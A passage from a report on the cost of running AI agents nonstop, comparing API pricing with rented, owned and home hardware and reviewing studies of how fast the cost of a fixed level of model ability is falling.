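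A single agent uses more electricity per token than many requests sharing a graphics card. At the 44.7 tokens a second in Hardware Corner's test and a draw of 390 watts, an RTX 5090 would take over six hours to write a million tokens. The electricity would cost 29 cents at Knoop and Holtmann's rate, about 60 to 290 times the costs they reported, although part of the gap comes from the larger model in Hardware Corner's test. Knoop and Holtmann's costs also rise steeply with context length, reaching $0.14 to $0.22 per million tokens with 32,000-token inputs and far fewer simultaneous requests. Even the workload they designed to imitate agents had an average input of about 2,000 tokens, a thirtieth of the nonstop agent's average context.

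Those figures also leave out the price of the hardware. Knoop and Holtmann estimate that the card adds 1 to 5 cents per million tokens over two years, but they assume an RTX 5090 bought for $2,000 and in heavy use. The nonstop agent writes 60 million tokens a month, so at current prices the gaming PC costs nearly $5 per million tokens written. Running several agents on one machine could lower that cost if their contexts fit in its memory.

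### How soon frontier ability reaches a home computer

Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one high-end gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024.

The data end in August 2025. That December, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) restated the lag as a year or less, with the policy implication that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available and unrestricted within a year.

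If the same lag held in December 2026, a gaming card could match the best models of December 2025 to June 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, which meets the definition of capable used here, came out just before that period, so a $294-a-month machine would be enough. There are good reasons to doubt this. Epoch AI measured the lag with exam questions, users' preferences between chatbot answers and a general index, none of which tests whether an agent can complete hours of work unaided. It also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be longer. The card's 32 GB must also hold the nonstop agent's long context, which leaves less room for the model.

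The hardware has also become more expensive. Epoch AI described the RTX 5090 as costing under $2,500, but in November 2026 it cost well over twice that. The shortage affects backers who already own a card differently, because they can download each better model that fits and pay only for electricity.

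## When is it cheaper to host a model than to pay by the token?

Hosting is almost never cheaper for a single agent, unless the backer already owns the hardware. A server big enough for a capable open-weight model can serve a hundred agents or more, but a backer running only one still pays the full rent. When enough agents share the server, each one costs far less than it would on a leading closed model's API. The cheapest open-weight APIs are still hard to beat on price, because their providers keep their servers busy with many customers.

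### Why one agent wastes a large server

When a GPU generates a token, it spends much longer reading the model's parameters from memory than doing arithmetic with them. If several requests are waiting, the GPU can batch them, reading each parameter once and using it for every request. Total output then grows almost in proportion to the number of requests, while each request slows down only slightly. The gain tapers off once doing the arithmetic, or reading the agents' separate contexts, takes as long as reading the parameters.

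A single agent gets no benefit from batching, and it leaves the GPUs idle while its tools run. At the speed vLLM measured, Kimi K3 would generate tokens for only about a fifth of the nonstop agent's running time.

Batching helps mixture-of-experts models less at first. For each token, Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts, and tokens from different agents usually need different ones. If the router spread its choices evenly, the share of experts needed to write one token for each of n agents would be:

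share of experts = 1 − (1 − 16/896)ⁿ

At each step, the GPUs read 1.8% of the expert data for one agent, 16.5% for ten and 83.5% for a hundred. Batching saves very little with ten agents, because the GPUs read about nine times as much expert data as they do for one. With a hundred agents writing at once, the GPUs read half as much per agent as they would for one agent alone, and with 400 they read a seventh as much. A large API provider has that many simultaneous requests, but few backers do.

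### Dividing the rent

If all the agents are equally busy, the cost of each is simple to calculate:

cost per agent = server rent ÷ agents served

Eight B200s, which can hold DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost $34,900 to $55,600 a month to rent at November prices. Split evenly, that would be $3,490 to $5,560 per agent for ten agents, or $349 to $556 per agent for a hundred. A single agent would bear the full cost.

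Dividing the server's rent by one agent's API bill gives the number of agents above which the server is cheaper. The table shows this number for the nonstop workload.

| API | Bill per agent, per month | Agents needed to justify the server |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $6,840 | 6–9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $5,340 | 7–11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1,710 | 21–33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, from Baseten | $351 | 100–159 |
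| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, from DeepSeek | $103 | 340–540 |

The top rows make hosting look like a better deal than it is, because V4 Pro is much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. V4.1-Flash is a fairer comparison, since a backer satisfied with V4 Pro's ability could use V4.1-Flash instead.

Hosting is harder to justify for light agents. Each has an API bill a fiftieth as large, so the server would have to run about 260 to 410 of them to compete on cost even with GPT-6.2 Astra.

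### How context memory limits the number

All the agents can share one copy of the parameters, but each needs its own key-value cache. The number that fit is therefore:

agents = context tokens that fit in GPU memory ÷ context tokens per agent

In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, eight B200s had room for about 22 million tokens of context alongside V4 Pro. That is enough for 195 nonstop agents at their longest context of 112,500 tokens, or 352 at their average. Eight B300s have 50% more memory but had room for nearly twice as many tokens, 43 million, because the model's parameters take up the same space on either server.

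These totals are far above the 3.1 million tokens in the set-up NVIDIA describes, probably because the software divides the work differently. SemiAnalysis kept each agent's context on one GPU, whereas some other methods put a full copy on every GPU, which would cut the amount of context eight GPUs can hold to about an eighth.

The model's design matters just as much. If V4 Pro needed 128 KB of memory per token, as Llama 3.1 8B does, the roughly 670 GB left over on eight B200s would hold only about 46 nonstop agents at their longest context.

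A server can handle more agents than its GPU memory has room for by moving some of their contexts to main memory, which is larger but slower. SemiAnalysis tested this with 384 simultaneous agents on the B300s and 196 on the B200s. On the B300s, 91% of the input came from the cache in GPU memory and just over 1% from main memory. On the B200s, the shares were 73% and nearly 20%. The GPUs had to process the remaining 7% or so in both cases.

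This method has limits. SemiAnalysis found that H200s, which have less memory, could serve V4 Pro to a few agents at a competitive cost. When many agents depended on main memory, however, the H200s became unreasonably slow.

### How many agents servers can run in tests

AgentX is the closest test to the nonstop workload. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the median call in its V4 Pro runs had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. The test counts an agent as active even while its tools run, so 196 agents may make fewer than 196 requests at once. Subagents can also briefly push the number of requests above the number of agents.

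A server can hold many agents and still be too slow for them. Quilici and colleagues describe a software change that raised V4 Pro's total output by 141% in one AgentX test but lengthened the median wait for a reply's first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Both waits are longer than the time the nonstop agent has for a whole turn. The agent would keep working, but much more slowly, so a backer should check the wait before relying on a figure for agents per server.

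At launch, AA-AgentPerf, the hardware test from Artificial Analysis, dealt with this problem by fixing a minimum speed and counting the agents a system could serve at that speed. The launch article lists three levels for V4 Pro. The easiest required 20 tokens a second, with 95% of replies starting within 10 seconds. The hardest required 180 tokens a second and a start within 3 seconds.

In the first results, Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per GPU for Nvidia's GB300 and 1.4 for the H200. NVIDIA reports the GB300's lead over the H200 at the hardest level, which requires agents to write about eight times as fast as the nonstop agent does on average. But the test agents' contexts were, on average, less than half as long as the nonstop agent's. The test's tools were also quick, with a median delay of about one second,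 according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*.

If a GB300 rents for the same price as a B300, running 57.5 agents per GPU costs $88 to $138 per agent per month. On H200s, the cost is about $2,300 to $3,600. DeepSeek charges $103 for the nonstop workload on V4.1-Flash, which is within the GB300 range. This suggests that a provider with modern, busy servers might be able to charge that little without losing money.

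A small backer cannot easily match the GB300's cost per agent, which NVIDIA attributes to a system that links 72 GPUs. A full system would serve about 4,100 agents and cost roughly $365,000 to $570,000 a month at B300 rents.

Power is a small part of the cost on this hardware. Wccftech reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300, or about 16 watts per agent, and 2,600 for the H200, or about 385 watts per agent. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 16 watts costs less than $2 a month. The test measures the power the chips draw, so cooling and the rest of the data centre would add to that cost.

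### Epoch AI's estimate for all AI chips

Epoch AI extended this kind of calculation to the whole world in an October 2026 report, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* The estimate starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). Epoch AI converted the shipments for 2025 to 2027 into an equivalent number of GB300s, then multiplied by the number of agents each could serve.

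Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimates that the same chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the strongest models, or about 1.9 billion on V4 Pro, which is 11 to 58 times as many. If Epoch AI used a rate for V4 Pro close to the 57.5 agents per GB300 in AA-AgentPerf, the estimate covers about 33 million GB300-equivalents, each able to serve one to five frontier agents.

Li and Bye also calculate that companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the computing capacity served paying customers at current API prices. Dividing that revenue by the hours those agents would work gives roughly $9 to $92 an hour, depending on which ends of the revenue and hours ranges are paired. The nonstop workload costs $9.50 an hour on GPT-6.2 Astra, near the bottom of that range.

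These are estimates of what the hardware could support. Delays in building data centres could leave some chips unused, and there may not be enough paying work for so many agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

AI inference capacity has been growing faster than computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the increase in computing power at 2.6×, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of the improvement comes from software. Quilici and colleagues report that one change to the SGLang serving program raised output by 27% in an AgentX test with 384 agents. A backer who owns a server can therefore hope to run more agents on it over time without buying new GPUs.

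### What low traffic does to the cost of a token

Comparisons between hosting and APIs often assume that the server is always busy. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% asked only for the model and the number of tokens. Patil instead calculates the cost from the output that a server achieves under real traffic:

cost per million output tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × output tokens per second)

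Patil tested three models, each at two levels of numerical precision, on one or two H100 GPUs that rented for $6.98 an hour each. The test sent between 1 and 200 requests a second, each with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. Mixtral 8x7B on two GPUs cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. Across the six set-ups, tokens cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much at the lightest traffic as at full load. On older A100 GPUs, they cost 7 to 11.4 times as much.

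Even the lightest traffic in the test was much heavier than one agent's, since it would take about 22 nonstop agents to send one request a second. Running a single nonstop agent alone on the same two H100s would cost about $168 per million output tokens, 11 times the highest cost Patil measured. But Patil's requests were much shorter than an agent's, so the results are a better guide to how much idle time raises the cost per token than to how many agents a server can handle.

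A backer also can't rely on the activity percentage in Nvidia's monitoring tool. Patil notes that it can be high even at one request a second, because it measures only the share of time the GPU is doing something.

### When an owned server pays for itself

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) were much more optimistic about hosting. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, they calculated how many months of API charges would equal the cost of buying and powering a server. They compared nine open-weight models with commercial APIs and assumed that each server ran at full speed for eight hours a day, 20 days a month.

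Small models recovered their hardware costs fastest. Compared with paying for GPT-5, running Qwen3-30B on a $2,000 RTX 5090 paid for itself in 2.5 months. Kimi-K2, which needed sixteen A100s costing $240,000, took 69.3 months against GPT-5 and 8.7 months against Claude 4 Opus, the most expensive API in the study.

Those prices are badly out of date. With the RTX 5090 at $6,599, the same formula gives about eight months for Qwen3-30B against GPT-6.2 Sol, and nearly 15 years against DeepSeek V4.1-Flash at off-peak prices. Both API models are also far stronger than a 30-billion-parameter model from 2025.

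The formula also suits agents poorly, even with new prices. It charges two thirds of the tokens at the output rate, but output is less than 1% of the nonstop agent's tokens, and it has no separate price for cached input. It assumes that Qwen3-30B generates 180 tokens a second during working hours, while one nonstop agent averages 23. Pan and colleagues also leave out staff and maintenance costs. Including them would lengthen the wait before hosting becomes cheaper.

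### imec's test with coding tasks

*How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, a newer comparison by the Belgian research institute imec, used real agent work. In the summer of 2026, imec ran the same 64 coding tasks on three open-weight models on data-centre GPUs and on Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API. All the models used Claude Code as their scaffold. The table gives the cost of one pass through all 64 tasks.

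| Model and hardware | Tasks solved | API | Bought, always busy | Bought, 30% busy | Rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one H200 | 37.1% | $57.67 | $0.43 | $1.43 | $1.62 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, four H200s | 41.9% | $2.13 | $1.90 | $6.33 | $7.19 |
| GLM-5.2, eight B200s | 63.3% | $92 | $13.84 | $46.12 | $71.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5% | $98 | – | – | – |

Opus 4.8 solved 40 of the 64 tasks. GLM-5.2 matched it but needed eight B200 GPUs. Qwen, the model that fits on a single GPU, solved just over a third of the tasks.

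The API's price for cached input had a large effect on whether hosting saved money. Alibaba offered no discount on cached input for Qwen, so renting an H200 cost about 1/35 as much as using the API. DeepSeek charged so little for cached input that an owner would have to keep four H200s busy 89% of the time for five years to match its price. For GLM-5.2, the hardware would have to be busy only 15% of the time to match the API price.

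imec spread the purchase price over five years and left out electricity and maintenance, so the true thresholds are higher. The costs also assume the most economical number of simultaneous sessions for each server, which a lone agent cannot provide.

GPU rents have risen since the test. The $71.23 cost of the GLM-5.2 run implies a rent of about $5.29 per GPU-hour. At November rents for a B200, the same run would cost $81 to $128, compared with $92 through the API, so renting could stop saving money.

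The cheapest model can be the best value if its failures do little harm. V4-Flash cost about 8 cents per solved task through DeepSeek's API, compared with $2.45 for Opus 4.8 and $1.76 for GLM-5.2 at the July rent. But V4-Flash left about 13 more tasks unsolved than Opus, and a backer who needs those tasks done would have to pay for a stronger model.

imec's GLM-5.2 server handled far fewer agents than the AgentX results would suggest. It reached its limit at about 16 sessions and 175 tokens a second, which is enough output for seven or eight nonstop agents. At that capacity, each agent would cost roughly $4,600 to $7,400 a month, no better than a leading closed model's API.

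The models were different, but the settings probably mattered too. imec suspects speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. This speeds up replies when few agents are active but can slow a crowded server. The AgentX results also benefited from months of work by chip makers and software developers. A backer without that expertise can't count on fitting a hundred agents on a rented server.

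Nonstop agents have one advantage over the human teams imec had in mind, which is that they would keep a server's load steady day and night. Developers leave a company's server nearly idle at night, and imec cites average utilisation of 15 to 22% for servers of this kind.

### The cheapest route for one agent and for a hundred

The table compares the monthly cost of running agents nonstop by each route. The owned-server figures spread a price of about $360,000, implied by imec's results, over three years and assume 1 kilowatt of power per GPU. They leave out cooling, repairs and staff.

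| Route | One agent | A hundred agents |
|---|---|---|
| API, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | $103 | $10,300 |
| API, Claude Fable 5.2 | $5,340 | $534,000 |
| Eight rented B200s, V4 Pro | $34,900–55,600 | $34,900–55,600 |
| 256 GB Mac Studios, V4-Flash | $333 | $33,300 |
| Eight owned B200s, V4 Pro | $10,900 | $10,900 |

For one agent, paying for a cheap API by the token is usually much cheaper than hosting a model. A $10,800 Mac Studio would save $70 a month after electricity compared with DeepSeek's API, so it would take almost 13 years to pay for itself. A home machine is cheapest if the backer already owns it and a model that fits on it is good enough, because the only remaining cost is about $16 to $77 a month for electricity. Renting a GPU makes sense mainly for a short period, when either the backer needs a modified model that no API offers or the API has no cache discount.

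For a hundred agents, the choice depends on the model. Using V4.1-Flash through an API costs about as much as owning eight B200s for three years, and it avoids the risk of buying a server that holds fewer agents than planned. Ownership would cost about a third less if the server lasted five years. Home machines are a poor choice at this scale because each agent would need its own Mac. imec could not get a DGX Spark, another desktop machine, to serve more than one or two sessions.

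Renting servers is most useful when many agents use an open-weight model whose API is expensive. Running one agent on Kimi K3 through Moonshot's API costs $3,690 a month, while renting a server with eight B300s, which can hold the model, costs $40,500 to $63,400 a month. Renting is cheaper if each server can support at least 11 to 18 agents, depending on the rent. Even if a hundred agents needed five servers, the rent would be $203,000 to $317,000 a month, compared with $369,000 through the API.

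A hundred light agents use only as many tokens as two nonstop ones, so the API is cheaper for them even with an expensive model. They would cost $207 a month on V4.1-Flash and about $13,700 on GPT-6.2 Astra, both well below the rent for eight B200s.

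## How fast is the cost of a given level of ability falling?

The cost of reaching a fixed score on AI benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to the most recent large measurement. An earlier study found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The cost is probably falling more slowly for an agent that works on long tasks, where 5-fold a year is a reasonable middle estimate and 2-fold a cautious one. At 5-fold, a $100 bill drops to $20 after a year.

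### How researchers measure the fall

Advertised token prices alone don't show how fast the cost of a given level of ability is falling. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of those prices, found that the median fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026, but the models on sale also changed over that period. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese article on AI costs, describes a model whose tokens cost a tenth as much but which needs 30 times as many to solve a hard problem, making the solution three times as expensive.

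Researchers therefore fix the ability and let the model vary. They choose a benchmark and a score on it, then find the cheapest model that reached that score at each date, counting all the tokens it used. Finally, they fit a straight line to the natural logarithm of the cost:

log(cost) = a − b × years

annual fall = e^b

For example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) traces the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam of PhD-level science questions. A model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could do it for $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. At a steady pace, that would be about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

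### The two main estimates

*The plunging price of thought*, an article by Roodman and Bye, summarises a longer Epoch AI report, Roodman (2026), which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, the cost of a given score fell 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the cost (0.53⁴) remains after a year, a 13-fold fall. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on the mathematics.

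The report compares several costs for each model. As Huxiu explains, a model usually scores higher if it reasons for longer, so each model has a curve of scores against costs. Overlaying the curves of many models shows the cheapest way to reach any score at a given date.

The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye report that the cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the logarithmic rate slows steadily between those points, the cost falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Claude Opus 4.5's level of ability would be starting its second year in December 2026, so the 9-fold figure would apply from then.

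*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, 2025, revised March 2026) provides the other main estimate. The researchers took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens that models used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models.

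Instead of following one score at a time, they fitted all the scores on a benchmark together:

log(cost) = a + c × score − b × years

The regression puts scores on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient b gives the annual fall in cost among models with equal scores. In the main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer would have little reason to choose it.

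| Benchmark | Annual fall, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, is the most relevant to agents but has the weakest data. The main estimate rests on 13 data points, and its interval ranges from a rise in cost to a 32-fold annual fall.

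Several differences probably explain why Epoch AI's rate is higher. Its data include the very cheap models of 2026, which were released too late for Gundlach and colleagues to include. It also searches more thoroughly for the cheapest reasoning setting, and its average doesn't include a software benchmark, which would lower it. The mix of scores also matters. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. That fits Epoch AI's finding that costs fall fastest for recently reached abilities.

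Both estimates are well below the top of the range in Epoch AI's earlier *LLM inference price trends*, which found that the price per token at a fixed score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the gap to reasoning models using more and more tokens, which the price per token doesn't capture. They also had more models per benchmark and no data from 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

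### What makes the cost fall

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in price among competition, chips and algorithms. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They therefore attributed any faster fall among closed models to competition cutting profit margins. They assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing fell 30% a year, and attributed the rest to algorithms. The table applies this method to their published rates for all best-value models and for the open-weight ones. Multiplying the three effects gives the total.

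| Cause | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper computing | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| **Total annual fall** | **5.3-fold** | **11.7-fold** |

The "algorithms" row covers everything that reduces the computing needed for a task. Its figure is uncertain because it includes whatever the other two rows don't explain. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an earlier work in progress by the same researchers, put this reduction at 3 to 10-fold a year.

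**Smaller models** that match larger, older ones account for part of the fall in cost. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every …* compares costs on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing and revising code. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a problem. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, reached the same score for about 0.14 cents a problem, more than 400 times less.

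Better models seem to lower costs more than techniques for using them do. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a study of what a correct answer costs, found that techniques such as taking the majority of a model's answers to the same question rarely improved accuracy enough to justify their cost. New lightweight, large and reasoning models each lowered the cost of solving a different kind of problem.

**Using fewer tokens per task** also lowers the cost. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4, which used much shorter reasoning than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7.

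**Better serving software** gets more output from the same GPUs. Reading a prompt mostly uses a GPU's arithmetic units, while writing a reply mostly uses its memory connection. Chunked prefill has the GPU read one customer's prompt while it writes another's reply, so both parts stay busy. In a simplified calculation in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), this cuts the time for a large batch of short requests by about 40%. Speculative decoding raises total output by another 1.6 to 2 times. Each technique gives its gain only once, so costs will keep falling this way only if developers keep finding new ones.

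Competition may explain the rapid early fall. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of ability can briefly charge a premium, until rivals catch up. Prices can also fall because investors cover part of the cost. Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies have sold their services at a loss. If so, some of the measured fall could reverse when the companies need to make a profit.

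OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol shows how hard these causes are to separate. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model earlier that autumn, at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's token prices were a fifth of Astra's for fresh input and output, and a tenth for cached input. At those prices, the nonstop workload, whose token counts are fixed, costs 14% of what it did with Astra. Lower prices could therefore explain the whole saving if the tests used cached input heavily. If the tests used little cached input, Sol must also have needed about a quarter fewer tokens. OpenAI doesn't disclose its models' sizes or its margins, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price cut came from a model that is cheaper to run and how much from a lower markup.

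### Does the fall extend to long agent tasks?

Most of the evidence on falling costs comes from questions with short, checkable answers. An agent that works for hours also has to recover from mistakes, keep track of its files and notice when a result is wrong. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on a benchmark may do worse at these tasks and need retries or human help, which the benchmark doesn't count.

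One measurement that includes agent work shows an even faster fall. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, uses Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and the cost per task of running its tests. Multi-step agent tasks make up 34% of the index and coding another 24%. A level of ability that cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 cost 2.2 cents by August, a 56-fold fall in under six months.

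That is good evidence that costs are falling for more than exam performance. But a model can reach a given index score by doing well on the other tests and poorly on the agent tasks, so the cost of agent work alone may have fallen less. The comparison also picks the cheapest model at each date, which favours models whose scores overstate their ability.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), by a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the slowest estimate. It combines 21,024 posted token prices with a single ability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores, and compares the prices of equally able models across the whole market, not just the cheapest. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given ability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the ability scale gave declines of 1.4- to 2.4-fold a year.

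The cost also fell unevenly. Half of the drop came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. There was no measurable drop from January to July 2026.

Zhu found flat prices during much of the period in which CatalystNeuro found a 56-fold fall. Zhu's index follows the whole market and counts price per token, so it misses a sudden bargain among the cheapest models and savings from shorter reasoning. Zhu's main estimate also stops in July 2026, around the time GPT-5.6 Luna came out. Adding August raises the annual fall to 2.1-fold, but Zhu attributes that month's drop to a change in the source of the price data. Even the price of the cheapest models above a fixed level of ability fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year in Zhu's data. However, the levels Zhu used were ordinary for January 2025, and costs fall more slowly at levels that many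 models have already passed.

Zhu's average also gives little-used models as much weight as popular ones. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, the annual fall was 7-fold with equal weights and about 22-fold when weighted by tokens used. Buyers of these models evidently moved towards better value, though the sample is small and covers only one year.

Zhu found no clear fall in the cost of a completed task, but this is weak evidence that the cost did not fall. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study.

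Zhu also found signs that some benchmark questions had leaked into models' training data. Six of the nine benchmarks the study could check behaved differently for newer models than for older ones. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models but slowed the estimated fall in price. If newer, cheaper models were trained on the questions, every estimate based on these scores will overstate how fast prices are falling.

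A nonstop agent's largest expense is cached input, and none of these studies tracks the price of cached input well. Gundlach and colleagues had no historical cache prices, so for SWE-bench Verified they applied current ones to past dates. Zhu left out cache discounts. Both could therefore have missed large savings like the one in GPT-6.2 Sol's cached price.

The other complication is bad for the backer, because an agent that never stops uses about the same number of tokens a day however few it needs for each task. If it switches to a model that reasons more briefly, it finishes more tasks, but the bill falls only if the price per token falls. The bill falls in proportion to the cost per task only if the agent stops after a fixed amount of work.

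### Why the newest models don't get cheaper

The cost of running the best available model has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running whichever model held the record on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, though the rate is uncertain because only five to seven models set the records on each benchmark. The cost rises because the number of tokens needed for a better score grows faster than the price per token falls. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the record costs ten times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one test of its o3 model in 2024.

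The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this follows from how developers now improve their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, has made models much better at reasoning. In Ord's analysis, most of that gain comes from models learning to make good use of longer chains of thought, and much less from better answers of the same length. A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. Progress of this kind would therefore keep making the best AI more expensive to run.

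Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, replied that the high cost of a new ability doesn't last. According to gu-log's account of the reply, the cost of a given ability falls 5 to 10-fold a year because models learn to reach the same answers with less reasoning and providers serve them more efficiently. An ability that is too expensive for routine use at first could cost as little as a tenth as much a year later.

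Gundlach and colleagues' data support part of Ord's argument. About half of the improvement in GPQA Diamond scores was associated with higher spending per question. But record scores in mathematics and software rose only 12 to 14% faster than they would have at constant cost. Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning in those two subjects, so if its gains came mainly from longer reasoning, higher spending should have accounted for more of the improvement there.

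Ord and Denain can both be right, because Ord is concerned with the cost of the best ability available at any time, and Denain with the cost of an ability that already exists. A backer who keeps an agent at the level of Opus 4.5 benefits from the fall that Denain describes, while one who always upgrades has to pay for the longer reasoning.

Upgrading can also raise token use because newer agents often take on longer jobs, keep more text in their context and start more subagents. A backer can curb this by leaving the scaffold's limits unchanged, although a cheap replacement model may need more steps than the old one.

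### Could demand for computing outrun supply?

A shortage of computing power could slow the fall in cost or temporarily reverse it. Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 GPUs could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. There were about 3.4 million of these GPUs, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

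The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

Demand appears to be growing faster. The number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, has been rising about 10-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. That could exceed what the chips can produce with long prompts.

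If these trends continue, Epoch AI expects tokens from large models to become more expensive, with the largest models reserved for valuable work such as programming. Other users would move to smaller models, which are improving so quickly that they might be at least as capable as the models those users had before.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate is rough. The demand figures mix small models with large ones, so they don't show how many people want a trillion-parameter model. The supply calculation also assumes that no input is cached. An agent rereads most of its context from the cache, so the chips could probably serve many more agents than the figure for long prompts suggests.

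Later evidence, however, suggests a shortage of AI chips. GPU rents rose sharply in 2026, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for the chips as exceeding supply. Gundlach and colleagues' assumption that computing gets 30% cheaper each year therefore did not hold for anyone renting GPUs by the hour. If rents instead rise 35% a year, a 3.2-fold gain from algorithms lowers the cost of a given ability only about 2.4-fold. Providers with more customers than they can serve also have little reason to cut their margins.

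### Three annual rates for a fixed level of ability

No study has measured the price of running an agent of a fixed ability level on multi-hour work. The three rates below cover the plausible range.

| | Annual fall | Fall per quarter | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2-fold | 16% | 12 months |
| Middle | 5-fold | 33% | 5.2 months |
| High | 13-fold | 47% | 3.2 months |

The low rate is consistent with Zhu's price per token, the relevant measure for an agent busy all day. It is also close to the 1.7-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest GPQA scores, and to the 2.4-fold fall that would remain if GPU rents kept rising. A backer should plan on this rate if the agent's work is hard to test or if computing power stays scarce.

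Several results are close to the middle rate of 5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' central estimates were 5.3-fold for science and 4.7-fold for software, and Roodman and Bye found 4.7-fold for a level first reached two years earlier. The software estimate is very imprecise, but it comes from the benchmark most like an agent's work. An agent kept at one level for several years would spend most of that time in the slower part of Epoch AI's curve, which is another reason to prefer 5-fold to 13-fold.

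The high rate is Epoch AI's average, and applying it here assumes that long agent tasks get cheaper as quickly as exam questions and games. It is most plausible for an ability that models have only recently reached. CatalystNeuro's 56-fold fall in six months shows that costs can fall faster than the 13-fold rate over short periods, but it is a poor guide to the following years.

A backer gets these savings only by changing models. Zhu found that models already on sale became just 7% cheaper a year, and that the rest of the fall came from better models entering the market at similar prices. The bill would stay flat for months, then drop when the agent switched to a cheaper model. Before each switch, someone would have to check that the new model could do the work.

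## How do changing prices alter what a backer must pay and how long an endowment lasts?

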